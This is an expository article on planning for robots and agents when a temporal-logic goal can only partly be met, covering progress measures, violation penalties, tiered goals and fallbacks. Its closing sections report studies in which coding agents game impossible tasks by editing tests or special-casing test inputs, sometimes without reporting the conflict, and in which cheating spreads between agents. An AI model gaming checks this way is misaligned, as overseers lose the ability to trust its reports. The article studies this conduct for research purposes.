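The objectives are ranked lexicographically, so a lower objective matters only when strategies tie on all the higher ones. Earlier planning methods for problems with unavoidable dead ends also looked for the lowest-cost strategy when success was uncertain. But their goal was a single target state, so they did not account for partial success.

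### Measuring progress

The method first gives every automaton state q a distance d(q) from success:

- d(q) = 0 if q is accepting.
- d(q) = the minimum, over the states q′ that can follow q, of d(q′) + 1/|δ(q, q′)|, if some path leads from q to an accepting state.
- d(q) = |Q|, the number of automaton states, if no such path exists.

Here |δ(q, q′)| is the number of labels on the arrow from q to q′, where each label assigns true or false to every proposition. Lacerda and colleagues assume that an arrow with more labels is easier to trigger, so they count it as shorter.

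The courier's formula has three propositions (a, b and x) and therefore eight labels.

| Automaton state | Shortest way to "done" | Labels on that arrow | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing delivered | a and b true at the same step | 2 | 0.5 |
| A only | b true | 4 | 0.25 |
| B only | a true | 4 | 0.25 |
| Done | Already there | | 0 |
| Violated | None | | 5 |

A move from q to q′ earns max(0, d(q) − d(q′)) in progress, provided no path leads back from q′ to q. Without this condition, a run could collect progress forever by repeating a loop. Under this rule, each delivery earns the courier 0.25, and entering corridor X too early earns nothing.

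Suppose the courier finds door A shut while it still has both parcels. All its options now tie on the first objective. Room B is open with probability 0.9, so trying it gives an expected progress of 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, while waiting for ever or entering X gives 0. The courier must also stay out of X on the way, because no arrow leads out of "violated" and a delivery made after entering X adds no progress. Measured from the start, a courier that always tries both rooms makes 0.45 progress on average, compared with 0.4275 for one that gives up at the first shut door.

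Lacerda and colleagues measure distance in the automaton alone, not in the product of the automaton and the building. In the product, no path leads from the shut door to "done", so all the courier's options would have infinite distance and tie again.

### From nine minutes to seven seconds

In the three-room office test, a robot that followed this ranking went to the nearest unvisited room whenever it found a closed door. Computing the robot's strategy took about nine minutes in total, which Lacerda and colleagues considered too long for such a small model.

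Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, replaced the three separate computations with a nested form of value iteration. The program stores the success probability, expected progress and expected cost for each state. It compares actions by probability first, by progress only if the probabilities are equal, and by cost only if progress is equal too. In most of their tests this took hardly longer than maximising the probability alone, and the difference was noticeable only for the largest models and specifications.

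Another planner, which maximised only the probability of success, produced no instructions for states in which success had become impossible, so the robot stopped at the first closed door.

The nested method depends on testing computed numbers for equality, which is safe in a zero-value state. In other states, a rounding error in the last digit of a probability could outweigh any amount of progress, so a careful implementation needs a tolerance.

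The 2019 method also ran on a real delivery robot in an innovation centre in Milton Keynes. The building covered more than 2,000 square metres and had four doors that the robot had to wait for somebody to hold open. Building the model, solving it and turning the result into robot commands took less than seven seconds. The formula accepted three outcomes: the sender never handed over an object, the receiver took it, or the sender got it back. In each case the robot then had to drive to one of several parking places so that it wouldn't be left standing next to the last person it had dealt with. Writing the lesser outcomes into the formula avoids many dead states. However, a returned parcel then satisfies the formula as fully as a delivered one, so any preference between them has to come from elsewhere.

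### Where progress runs out

Suppose door A is shut and the courier robot has delivered to B. The robot can make no more progress, so its options tie on the first two objectives. The computed strategy ends here, and the ranking doesn't stop the robot's other software from sending it into X.

The test for the worst optimal strategy shows the size of this gap. Among the strategies that maximise the success probability first and progress second, the highest probability of entering X too early is still 0.19. With probability 0.09, the courier finds A shut, delivers to B and then enters X. With probability 0.09, it delivers to A, finds B shut and then enters X. With probability 0.01, it finds both doors shut and then enters X. Maximising progress makes the courier try both rooms but does not protect the fire exit.

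The objective also gives the courier no reason to prefer one action over another once it has broken the formula. Suppose somebody pushes the courier into X for a moment while it has both parcels on board and both doors are open. The automaton moves to "violated", where neither leaving X nor delivering the parcels earns anything.

A separate objective for X closes the first gap. The designer can set a penalty of 1 for every step that the courier spends in X before making both deliveries, and rank this penalty below progress and above time. The courier can always avoid X in this building, so the probability of entering it falls from as much as 0.19 to 0. Penalizing every step also gives a courier that somebody has pushed into X a reason to leave. If the designer penalized only the first step, the tie would return after that step. The program has to compute this objective on the full model instead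 of the trimmed one.

Ranking the charge first would be risky in a building where movements can fail. If every trip carried a one-in-a-million risk of ending in X, the best strategy would be never to leave the starting point. Some lexicographic methods therefore allow slack, letting a strategy fall short of the best value on a higher objective by a set amount if this helps a lower one. Lacerda and colleagues left slack out because their three objectives are so closely related that it would change little. But if a safety rule ranked above deliveries, a slack of 0.001 could decide whether the robot moves at all.

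### How a progress measure can mislead

The starting distance of 0.5 comes from an impossible event, in which the courier delivers to A and B at the same step although the rooms are in different places. If the designer removes all labels in which two propositions are true at once, the distances become 2, 1 and 0.

With two parcels, this doesn't change the choice of strategy, because both deliveries earn the same amount either way. With three, the original formula gives distances of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0 for zero, one, two and three deliveries, so the first delivery earns twice as much as the second or the third. Suppose the courier can't deliver all three, and must choose between delivering exactly one for certain and a gamble that delivers two with probability 0.6 and otherwise none. The safe choice earns 0.25 and the gamble earns an average of 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.225, so the courier plays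 safe, even though the gamble delivers more parcels on average (1.2 against 1).

The 2019 version replaces 1/|δ(q, q′)| with log₂(2ⁿ/|δ(q, q′)|), where n is the number of propositions. The distances for three parcels are then 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the courier gambles. Lacerda and colleagues call the two measures qualitatively equivalent because both put the automaton states in the same order. But expected progress also depends on the size of the gaps between states, so the measures can favour different strategies.

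Neither version accounts for which routes the building leaves open. Suppose the goal is to deliver a parcel to room A, or else to leave it at the front desk and have somebody sign for it later. Leaving it at the desk rules out a delivery to A. At the start, four of the eight labels complete the goal through room A, so the distance is 0.25. Once the parcel is at the desk, four labels contain a signature, so the distance is still 0.25 and leaving the parcel there counts as no progress. If room A is shut and everyone who could sign has gone home, the courier therefore has no reason to leave the parcel at the desk rather than keep carrying it. The logarithmic measure has the same fault, since it gives a distance of 1 in both states. Measuring distance in the automaton alone keeps it finite at a shut door, but the shortest route may then lead through that door.

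### Paying for violations

Minimum-violation planning starts from safety rules instead of tasks, and looks for a controller that breaks them for as short a time as possible. Unlike progress, this gives a courier in X a reason to leave. But on its own it gives the courier no reason to deliver anything, because a courier that never leaves the hall breaks no rules.

Weighted skipping, which Lacerda and colleagues adapted to MDPs for comparison, lets the designer weigh breaking a rule against leaving a task undone. The planner may act as if an event had or hadn't happened, but it incurs a penalty set by the designer. Suppose the only open route to room B leads through X for three steps, the penalty for skipping the delivery is 10, and the penalty for ignoring each step in X is 1. The courier drives through X, because the total penalty of 3 is less than 10. If the penalty were 4 per step, the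 total would be 12, and the courier would leave the parcel undelivered. Progress through the automaton can't express this trade-off, because a single step in X ends all progress.

The flexibility makes the model much larger, because it has to include every skip in every state. In the six-room office, the model for visiting four rooms had about 17 million states and transitions, and the program ran out of memory with five. On the original three-room task, weighted skipping and progress produced the same strategy.

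Cai and colleagues penalise violations in tasks that never end. Their relaxed product lets the robot choose the automaton's next move even if the propositions for that move aren't true. It then penalises the robot according to how far the actual label is from one that would have allowed the move. In one version of their example with two bases, obstacles surround the first, but the robot can keep visiting the second, taking a penalty whenever it treats the first as visited. Cai and colleagues prove that the relaxed product always contains an accepting end component, so there is always something to optimise, and that the robot can still complete a feasible task without penalty.

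They minimise the average charge per step over an infinite run. This suits a patrol, but it would not protect corridor X. A courier that enters X a thousand times and then stays out has a long-run average charge of 0, the same as one that never enters it.

To combine violations with ordinary costs, Cai and colleagues multiply the cost of each step by e^(βv), where v ≥ 0 is the size of the violation at that step and β is a large number. They state that a large enough β guarantees that reducing violations takes priority over reducing ordinary costs. This is true if all violations have the same size and all steps the same cost, but not in general. Suppose one strategy commits a violation of size 2 in 10% of its steps and another a violation of size 1 in 30%. The first has the lower average violation, 0.2 against 0.3. But with β = 10 and a cost of 1 per step, the first has an average combined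 cost of about 49 million and the second about 6,600, so the optimiser picks the second. With a large β, the optimiser avoids the most serious violations first, even if this means more violation overall. A designer might want that for a fire exit, but should choose it deliberately.

### Operators that expire

Littman and colleagues change the logic itself, using a geometric version of LTL in which each temporal operator applies only for a random number of steps. The operator continues at each step with probability μ, so it expires after 1/(1 − μ) steps on average. "Always good" then requires the agent to stay in the good state until the operator expires, while "eventually" and "until" require the agent to succeed before it expires.

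This breaks the tie in the measure-zero case of staying in a good state for ever. Let p be the probability that an action keeps the agent in the good state, and V the probability of satisfying the expiring version of "always good". At each step, one of two things happens:

- With probability 1 − μ the operator expires, and the agent has succeeded.
- With probability μ the operator continues. The agent then has to stay in the good state, which happens with probability p, after which it faces the same problem again.

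So V = (1 − μ) + μpV, which gives

V = (1 − μ) / (1 − μp).

With μ = 0.9, the action that keeps the agent in place with probability 0.999 has a value of about 0.99, and the one with probability 0.5 has a value of about 0.18. Under ordinary LTL both have the value 0. (The formula printed in the paper is slightly different, but its description of the operator leads to this one. Its later tables use μ for the chance of expiring.)

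The expiring operator also makes learning easier. With μ = 0.9, an error of 0.001 in estimating p changes V by at most about 0.009. Under ordinary LTL, the same error could be the difference between certain success and certain failure.

The designer has to choose μ, and it can be too high or too low. As μ approaches 1, V approaches 0 for every p below 1 and the tie gradually returns. A lower μ makes the agent favor shorter routes, even riskier ones. In Lacerda and colleagues' office, the robot took a detour to avoid a 0.2 risk of failure. With μ = 0.9, a detour of three extra steps multiplies the chance of finishing in time by 0.9³ = 0.729, which is worse than the 0.8 of the direct route, so the robot would take the direct route despite the risk.

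Expiring operators don't help in dead states. If door A is permanently shut, the probability of delivering there before the operator expires is 0 for every μ. A courier that has entered X too early has also failed for good, as in ordinary LTL.

### Goals in tiers

Instead of deriving a ranking from one formula, the designer can write several goals. For their multi-tier goals, De Giacomo and colleagues use a list of LTLf formulas in which each is at least as demanding as the one before. Every run that satisfies one tier also satisfies all the lower ones. The courier's list could be:

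1. The run ends with the courier outside X or with both parcels delivered.
2. In addition, the courier never enters X before making both deliveries.
3. In addition, it delivers at least one parcel.
4. In addition, it delivers both.

The fourth tier is the original goal. After every history, an adaptive strategy must guarantee the highest tier that the agent can guarantee at that point, and it must keep the highest tier still possible within reach in case the environment helps. If that help lets the agent guarantee a higher tier, the strategy must do so from then on.

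De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot. It should clean office D, preferably clean a laboratory too, and ideally clean the laboratory first. The building manager may close the gates to the laboratory at any time, locking the robot in if it is inside. An adaptive robot cleans the office by a route that avoids the gates, then cleans the laboratory if the gates are still open. A best-effort strategy for cleaning both rooms might start with the laboratory and get stuck there, while a best-effort strategy for the office alone might stop once the office is clean.

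Tiers also settle a case that best effort does not. Suppose door B is open and a colleague may open door A at any time until six o'clock. Both a best-effort courier and an adaptive courier may try door A first. If nobody comes, the complete goal becomes impossible, so the best-effort courier may keep the parcel for B forever. The adaptive courier must still deliver that parcel, because it can guarantee the third tier, and it must stay out of X throughout.

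The time limit is essential. If the colleague might come at any time, however late, a courier that has delivered to B can always keep the fourth tier possible by waiting one more step, so the definition requires it to keep waiting until the colleague comes. But the definition also requires the courier to guarantee the third tier, and an LTLf goal counts as achieved only if the run ends. No strategy can meet both requirements, although De Giacomo and colleagues state that an adaptive strategy always exists. In this case, their algorithm drops the requirement to wait and lets the courier stop after delivering to B. The difficulty resembles the one in the game where a player can always ask for help once more. A designer can avoid it by including a limit on waiting in the model.

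The algorithm first solves two games for each tier, one against the environment and one with its help, as in best-effort synthesis. It then solves a further game for each pair of tiers, to find the states from which the agent can guarantee the lower tier while keeping the higher one possible. A state joins this set if the agent has an action that meets two conditions:

- At least one reaction of the environment leads to a state already in the set.
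- Every other reaction rules out the higher tier but leaves the lower one enforceable.

The courier's four tiers make six pairs. As the robot runs, the program looks up which tiers are enforceable or possible in the current state and chooses the matching stored strategy. The work grows with the square of the number of tiers. The problem has the same worst-case complexity, in the size of the formulas and the domain, as best-effort synthesis for one goal. De Giacomo and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unknown how much computation the method needs in practice.

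If no tier can be satisfied any more, the computed strategy ends. The first tier in the courier's list makes this less likely, because a courier that somebody has pushed into X can still satisfy it by leaving. But its parcels no longer count, because the third and fourth tiers include the rule it has broken.

### Goals without an order

Deliveries can still count after an accident if the designer states the goals separately. In *Multi-Property Synthesis*, Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues (2026) take an unordered set of LTLf goals and compute which of them the agent can guarantee together. The courier's goals could be "deliver to A", "deliver to B" and "stay out of X until both deliveries are made". If door A is permanently shut and door B is open, the courier can guarantee the last two. If both doors are open but the courier has accidentally entered X, it can still guarantee both deliveries.

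Checking every combination of n goals separately would take up to 2ⁿ games. Weinhuber and colleagues instead solve one game, working backwards over pairs (s, C) of a state s and a set of goals C. A pair is solved if all the goals in C already hold at s, or if the agent has an action that leads to a solved pair with the same C whatever the environment does.

The symbolic version adds one true-or-false variable kᵢ for each goal, which is true if goal i belongs to C. If fᵢ(Z) means that goal i holds in state Z, the computation starts from

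w₀(Z, K) = (k₁ → f₁(Z)) ∧ … ∧ (kₙ → fₙ(Z)).

The rest is the same as in the symbolic algorithm for a single goal. The implications save much of the work because an agent that can guarantee a set of goals can also guarantee every subset of it, and one short formula covers all the subsets without listing them.

Weinhuber and colleagues compared their tool, MPSynth, with a program that tries the combinations one by one and skips any that contain a set it has already found impossible. The table shows the largest listed instance of each benchmark family.

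| Benchmark | Goals | States | MPSynth | One combination at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 6 | 15,625 | 0.07 s | 0.16 s |
| Counter | 5 | 373,920 | 4.7 s | 60.7 s |
| Until | 10 | 60 million | 563 s | 2,640 s |
| Next | 7 | 105 million | 612 s | 4,925 s |
| Robot navigation | 17 | 101 million | 1,003 s | 2,813 s |

The paper reports that MPSynth is up to two orders of magnitude faster than the older method. In its list of representative instances, speedups of about 100 times occur only where both programs finish within 0.02 seconds. Where the older method took more than a second, MPSynth was between 1.6 and 13 times as fast. That is still useful, although both methods have the same worst-case complexity.

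The guarantee holds whatever the environment does, so it doesn't cover goals that depend on a colleague's help. Weinhuber and colleagues plan to let the strategy move to a larger set of goals when the environment turns out to help, as multi-tier strategies already do. They also leave weighted goals and probabilities to future work.

### Who chooses the ranking

Sometimes the agent can guarantee either of two sets of goals but not both, and neither set contains the other. Suppose again that door A is permanently shut and the only open route to room B leads through X. The courier can either deliver to B or stay out of X. MPSynth would find both options, but the logic doesn't rank them. The person waiting for the parcel and the person responsible for fire safety, neither of whom is likely to be the programmer, may well disagree about which is better.

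With a list of tiers, somebody has to make this decision by writing down the order, and with weighted skipping, by choosing a weight for each step in X. If outcomes are ranked by progress through the automaton, the courier leaves the parcel undelivered, because entering X ends all progress. That may be the right choice, but it follows from how the original formula combined the deliveries with the rule about X, and whoever wrote the formula may not have considered this case.

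Even the order of the first two objectives, the probability of complete success and then progress, is a choice. Suppose the courier's battery is low. It can deliver to B with certainty, or it can wait at door A, with a 0.001 chance that a colleague comes in time for it to make both deliveries. If nobody comes, its battery runs out and it delivers nothing. Under Lacerda and colleagues' ranking, the courier waits, because any increase in the probability of complete success outweighs any amount of progress. They note that a designer can swap the two objectives. The courier would then go to B, where it makes 0.25 progress instead of an expected 0.0005. But the swap can go wrong, because a strategy that maximises progress may reliably come close to success and have no chance of achieving it.

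People find it easier to compare outcomes than distances or weights. Before choosing a method, a designer can list the ways a run might end, such as "one parcel delivered, X clear" or "both delivered, ten minutes in X", and ask the people affected to rank them. The designer can then check whether the encoding matches their answers by searching for the worst strategy that the finished ranking still counts as optimal. For the courier with the progress objective alone, this search finds a strategy in which the robot delivers what it can and then parks in front of the fire exit.

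## Giving the agent a fallback

To keep the courier from ending up in front of the fire exit, the designer can give it an acceptable outcome to aim for when it can't achieve the full goal. It might stop somewhere harmless, restore the earlier state, report the problem or hand the task over. Each fallback is itself a temporal-logic goal, and each has a different weakness.

| Fallback | The courier's version | What can go wrong |
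|---|---|---|
| Stop | F G parked: go to the parking bay and stay there | The battery runs out on the way |
| Restore | F returned: take undelivered parcels back to the mail room | The mail room has closed |
| Report | F reported: send a message about the shut door | Nobody reads the message |
| Hand over | F accepted: give the parcels to a colleague | Nobody is on duty |

### Why "deliver or stop" keeps the courier at home

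Joining a fallback to the goal with "or" can let the agent satisfy the formula without attempting the goal. Suppose a courier must either make both deliveries or return the parcels to the mail room. If it starts in the mail room, it can satisfy this formula with probability 1 by handing the parcels straight back.

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and q the chance that the fallback is still available after a failed attempt. A courier that tries to deliver the parcels satisfies the formula with probability p + (1 − p)q. Suppose the mail room closes at six and half of all failed attempts end after that, so q = 0.5. If p = 0.81, trying scores 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.905. Returning the parcels without trying scores 1, so the optimal courier never sets out. If the mail room stays open all night, q is 1 and both options score 1, so the courier has no reason to prefer delivering the parcels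 to returning them.

An "or" is safer when the agent can't choose which half applies. *The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a parent who has to go shopping, pick up a child and drive home, unless the other parent calls to say they will pick up the child. The driver doesn't control whether that call comes, so can't choose to skip the pickup. In the same way, the courier's formula could accept a returned parcel only after the robot has found a door shut. But the designer then has to foresee every event that might justify giving up. This formula, for example, has no branch for a broken wheel.

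The model also needs a way to represent stopping. Wells and colleagues add a "terminate" action that always leads to an end state the agent cannot leave. In their construction, an agent that terminates before satisfying the goal has failed. A designer can keep the action but give early termination its own value.

### Ranking the outcomes

Let success be worth 1, the fallback c and an error 0, with c between 0 and 1. Stopping at once is worth c, and trying is worth p + (1 − p)qc. Trying is better when

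p > c(1 − q) / (1 − qc).

With c = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the threshold is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The courier's chance of success is 0.81, so it should try. The table gives the threshold for other values.

| | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 |
| c = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0 |
| c = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0 |

At q = 0 the threshold equals c, so the designer can choose c by asking the people affected how likely success would have to be to justify an attempt that left nothing to fall back on. Their answer can change the courier's behaviour. At q = 0.5, the courier should stay at home if c is above about 0.895.

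A lexicographic ranking with success first would remove the need to choose c, but any chance of success would then outweigh the fallback, as with progress. With c = 0.8, an attempt that carries even a 1% risk of losing the fallback is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 4%, so a courier with a 0.1% chance of meeting a colleague would go home. An attempt also needs a time limit, because a courier that waits at the door forever never reaches the fallback (q = 0).

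In a longer task, the agent can make the comparison at every step. Value iteration does this if the designer assigns 1, c and 0 to the three kinds of ending. The designer can also give partial progress its own value, so that delivering one parcel and returning the other ranks above returning both. Once the courier finds door A permanently shut, its chance of complete success is 0. Continuing to try for both deliveries is then worth at most qc, so the courier should take the fallback immediately if any delay puts the fallback at risk. If q is 1, taking the fallback now or later has the same value, and a small penalty for delay breaks the tie.

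The calculation so far assumes that the fallback always works if the agent chooses it immediately. If it works only with probability f, stopping is worth cf and the threshold becomes c(f − q)/(1 − qc). With f = 0.9, c = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the threshold drops from 0.67 to 0.53. A designer who overestimates the fallback's reliability therefore makes the robot too cautious.

### Duties that begin with a violation

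Some fallbacks are duties that apply only after the agent has broken a rule. Logicians call them contrary-to-duty obligations. In an example from *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent has to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it isn't full, has to make sure that somebody places an order next. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds such duties in the EU's AI law, where violating certain obligations creates an obligation to take corrective action.

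A single temporal formula handles these duties badly. Suppose, for simplicity, that the courier must never enter corridor X, and that if it does enter, it must leave at the next step:

A = G ¬x

B = G (x → ○¬x)

A courier that never enters X never has to leave it, so every run that satisfies A also satisfies B. "A and B" is therefore equivalent to A and adds no duty to leave X. If somebody pushes the courier into X, the formula is permanently violated, and all the courier's actions rank equally. "A or B" is equivalent to B, which doesn't ban entering X, so the courier may take a short cut through X whenever it can cross in one step.

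Logicians disagree about how serious this problem is. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), Guido Governatori argued that LTL might be unsuitable for checking whether a system complies with real-life norms, and constructed a paradox from obligations, permissions and contrary-to-duty obligations. Alechina replied in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* (2016) that the paradox arises only from a naive translation of "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true". LTL can describe a run in which somebody collects personal information despite a prohibition but later compensates for each violation.

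For the courier, Alechina's reply is correct but incomplete. LTL can distinguish runs that satisfy A, runs that satisfy only B, and runs that satisfy neither. It can't rank them from best to worst, so the designer has to add the ranking, as with success, fallback and error.

### Penalties for each violation

Researchers who teach norms to learning agents add this order through rewards. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a "bolt", named after a *Star Wars* device that keeps droids obedient. The bolt monitors the agent's run and gives an extra reward when the run satisfies an LTLf rule. The agent still receives its ordinary rewards, so it learns to do its job while conforming to the rules as far as possible.

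Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) found in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* that this works poorly for conditional rules, because an agent also satisfies such a rule when its condition never arises. In their example, a travelling merchant earns 50 points for each resource it gathers and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. A rule forbids cutting wood, and the bolt gives r points for every step at which the merchant has kept the rule. With a discount factor of 0.9, no value of r works, because r has to exceed 103.1 to stop the merchant from cutting wood but be below 60.0 to stop it from lingering among bandits to collect more points instead of finishing its journey.

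Neufeld and colleagues therefore penalised violations instead. Each rule has its own automaton and penalty, so breaking one rule doesn't cancel the others. They gave the merchant two rules. It must stay out of dangerous areas (penalty 5), and if bandits attack it in one, it must hand over its goods (penalty 120). The only way to the market led through one dangerous area. The merchant gave up its goods there, then avoided a second dangerous area even though the route through it offered more resources.

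The merchant avoided the second area only because the program resets a rule's automaton after each violation. Without the reset, the automaton stays in its violated state, so the merchant is no worse off for entering another dangerous area. Its options then tie as the courier's did, but only with respect to that one rule.

The penalties of 5 and 120 came from trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, the same three researchers treat each rule as a separate objective, let the designer rank the rules, and compute the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. For the merchant's two rules, these penalties were 2.9 and 67.7. They also tested a conflict between reaching the market before sunset and staying out of danger. With only the danger rule, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. When the sunset rule was added and ranked above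 it, the merchant crossed the one dangerous area it couldn't avoid and kept out of the other.

The resulting strategies provably minimise violations in the chosen order, although the method discounts later violations. Even on the small grid in the sunset example, computing the penalties took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

Penalties can also depend on whether the agent caused its own problem. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) considers a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. The emergency creates an exception, so there is no reason to penalise the driver. But if an agent's own earlier actions have left it unable to obey all its rules, the designer might penalise each remaining option by a different amount. This gives the agent a reason to choose the least bad option and to avoid getting into that position.

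A designer should test contrary-to-duty rules separately, because a well-trained agent may rarely break the rule that triggers them. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a test that places the agent in the states that follow a violation and checks whether it meets the new obligation from there. The researchers forced a drone to move north and then ran the check. For the courier, the designer can start the model inside corridor X and check that the robot drives out.

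### Failures that nobody can undo

Some violations can't be repaired by any later duty. If the courier hands a confidential parcel to a stranger, reporting the mistake won't make the stranger forget the contents. The best protection is to check such actions before the agent takes them.

The game methods described earlier can find these actions. The designer solves the game for the fallback alone, which gives the set of states from which the agent can guarantee it. An action that might lead out of this set puts the fallback at risk. While the courier stays inside the set, q is 1 and it loses only time by trying. Before the courier leaves the set, the program can compare p with the threshold or request a person's permission.

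Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, propose similar rules for agents built on language models. One rule would allow an irreversible action only if it follows from an authorised plan. Another would require the agent's justification for the action to follow from earlier plans in its record. They also suggest checking before deployment whether an agent could reach a high-impact action before it has the evidence the action requires. Most of this is still a proposal. When they surveyed work on agent reliability, they found specifications for permissions, budgets and the order of actions, but none of exactly this kind for irreversible actions.

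These rules depend on how the program records events. Barke and Murali describe an agent that is allowed to reply to certain emails. It reads one, leaks a password and then sends its reply. A monitor that records only reading and replying detects no violation. A "restore" fallback has the same weakness, because a program can undo only the changes it has recorded.

Since any fallback may fail, the designer can rank several. The courier might first try to hand the parcels to a colleague, then try to take them to the mail room, and otherwise park and send a message. The last fallback should depend as little as possible on anything outside the agent. Stopping on the spot requires almost nothing, but it is the wrong choice in front of a fire exit, so the courier needs to leave X before it stops.

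### Coding agents with impossible tasks

Language models usually face a low chance of success, or one that they misjudge, rather than a computed table of values in which every action scores exactly 0. If their training rewarded only success, giving up earned no reward, while a guess or a trick might have.

Several studies have tested what coding agents do when honest success is impossible. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from two coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. They either altered one expected result or added a second test that required a different answer to the same input. The instructions told the agents to follow the specification, stop if they found a faulty test, and leave the tests alone. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating, for example by editing a test or writing code that recognised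 the test's input.

The cheating rate depended heavily on the kind of task. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of realistic multi-file tasks with one altered result and on 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of short programming problems with one altered result. The rate also depended on how the instructions were worded. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one of the looser prompts and 1% under the strictest. On multi-file tasks with contradictory tests, the rate was 54% under strict instructions and 66% under a looser prompt.

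An agent that followed the instruction to stop and explained the problem would be asked to continue, because the test program required a fixed number of turns and returned every failed submission with feedback. Zhong and colleagues then added a phrase that the agent could submit to request human help and end the run. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the multi-file tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

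Newer models differ even more. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. One task was to recognise palindromes while ignoring punctuation, but a test required the program to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, but also that a task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts.

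| Model | Attempts with cheating | Share of those in which the report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

In 97% of the cheating attempts, the model recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification. Models that cheat equally often can differ in how often they report it. In the table, Kimi K3 cheated as often as Qwen3.7-Plus but usually told the user.

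Ozer and Nti then added an instruction to prioritize the specification over a contradictory test, leave that test failing, and explain the conflict. They also told the agent that such a report was an acceptable outcome. No model cheated in the 280 attempts that followed, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. The experiment doesn't show whether the priority or the acceptable fallback produced this result, because the instruction contained both. The tasks were also small, and strict instructions were much less effective on the multi-file tasks in ImpossibleBench.

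Agents can also pass up an available fallback when they see that cheating is accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments in which agents could report a faulty test or submit honest code that failed it. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated when they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Among lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated after reading a single sentence stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that saw an empty record and no such sentence. In the ranking, acceptance gives an error the same value as a success. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

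Seeing that an honest teammate had used the fallback did little to keep other agents from cheating. When a teammate's record included a note that it had aborted the task, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note. Explicit warnings in the team chat worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

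### Training a model to fall back

A designer has to anticipate a problem to write instructions for it, so they may prefer to train the model to fall back on its own. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ranking as above, with a reward of 1 for success, c for the fallback and 0 for an error. The natural training objective is the expected reward, p_S + c·p_F, where p_S, p_F and p_E are the model's probabilities of success, fallback and error on a task.

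Training with this objective often produced a model that always fell back. Early in training, the model succeeds so rarely that falling back earns more reward on average than attempting the goal. But a model that always falls back gets no practice at the goal, so it doesn't improve.

It then has great difficulty returning to the task, because policy-gradient methods adjust a model in proportion to the slope of the objective. Suppose that the three probabilities come from three adjustable scores through a softmax, the standard function for turning scores into probabilities. Raising the score for success then changes the expected reward at the rate

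p_S · (1 − p_S − c·p_F).

If the model falls back 99% of the time and succeeds 0.1% of the time, this slope is about 0.0006 for c = 0.4. Arora and colleagues prove more generally that the slope shrinks to 0 as any one outcome becomes certain.

Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different objective:

(1 − c) · log p_S + c · log(1 − p_E).

The logarithm of a small probability changes steeply, so a model that almost never succeeds still has a strong incentive to succeed more often. In the same example, the slope is about 0.6, a thousand times greater. The program estimates the probabilities from a batch of attempts at each task. If every attempt fails, the first term contributes nothing to that update, so making many attempts per task helps.

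They first tested the method on a maze. An agent could reach a goal within 50 steps or go to a safe square much easier to reach, and hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. With c = 0.4, two standard policy-gradient methods, GRPO and RLOO, reached a fallback rate of 100% within a few training steps, even though every maze had a solution. For RLOO, every tested value of c from 0.3 upwards led to this collapse, while c = 0.1 drove the fallback rate towards 0. GracefulRL learned to use both options, and it succeeded more often and made fewer errors than two stronger alternatives.

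Arora and colleagues trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to play Minesweeper, where a wrong move cannot be undone, and tested it on 500 new boards. Clearing the board counted as success, revealing a mine ended the game with an error, and surviving to the last turn with the board unfinished counted as the fallback.

| Training method | c | Error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0 | 17.0% | 67.4% |
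| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 13.4% | 66.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 6.0% | 77.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 5.6% | 73.6% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

The model trained on success alone made most of its errors late in the game. As time ran out, playing safe earned it no reward, but a risky move might still win. With c = 0.5, errors stayed rare to the end, and the model also succeeded more often. Arora and colleagues suggest that the fallback reward may steer the model towards safer positions, from which it is easier to win.

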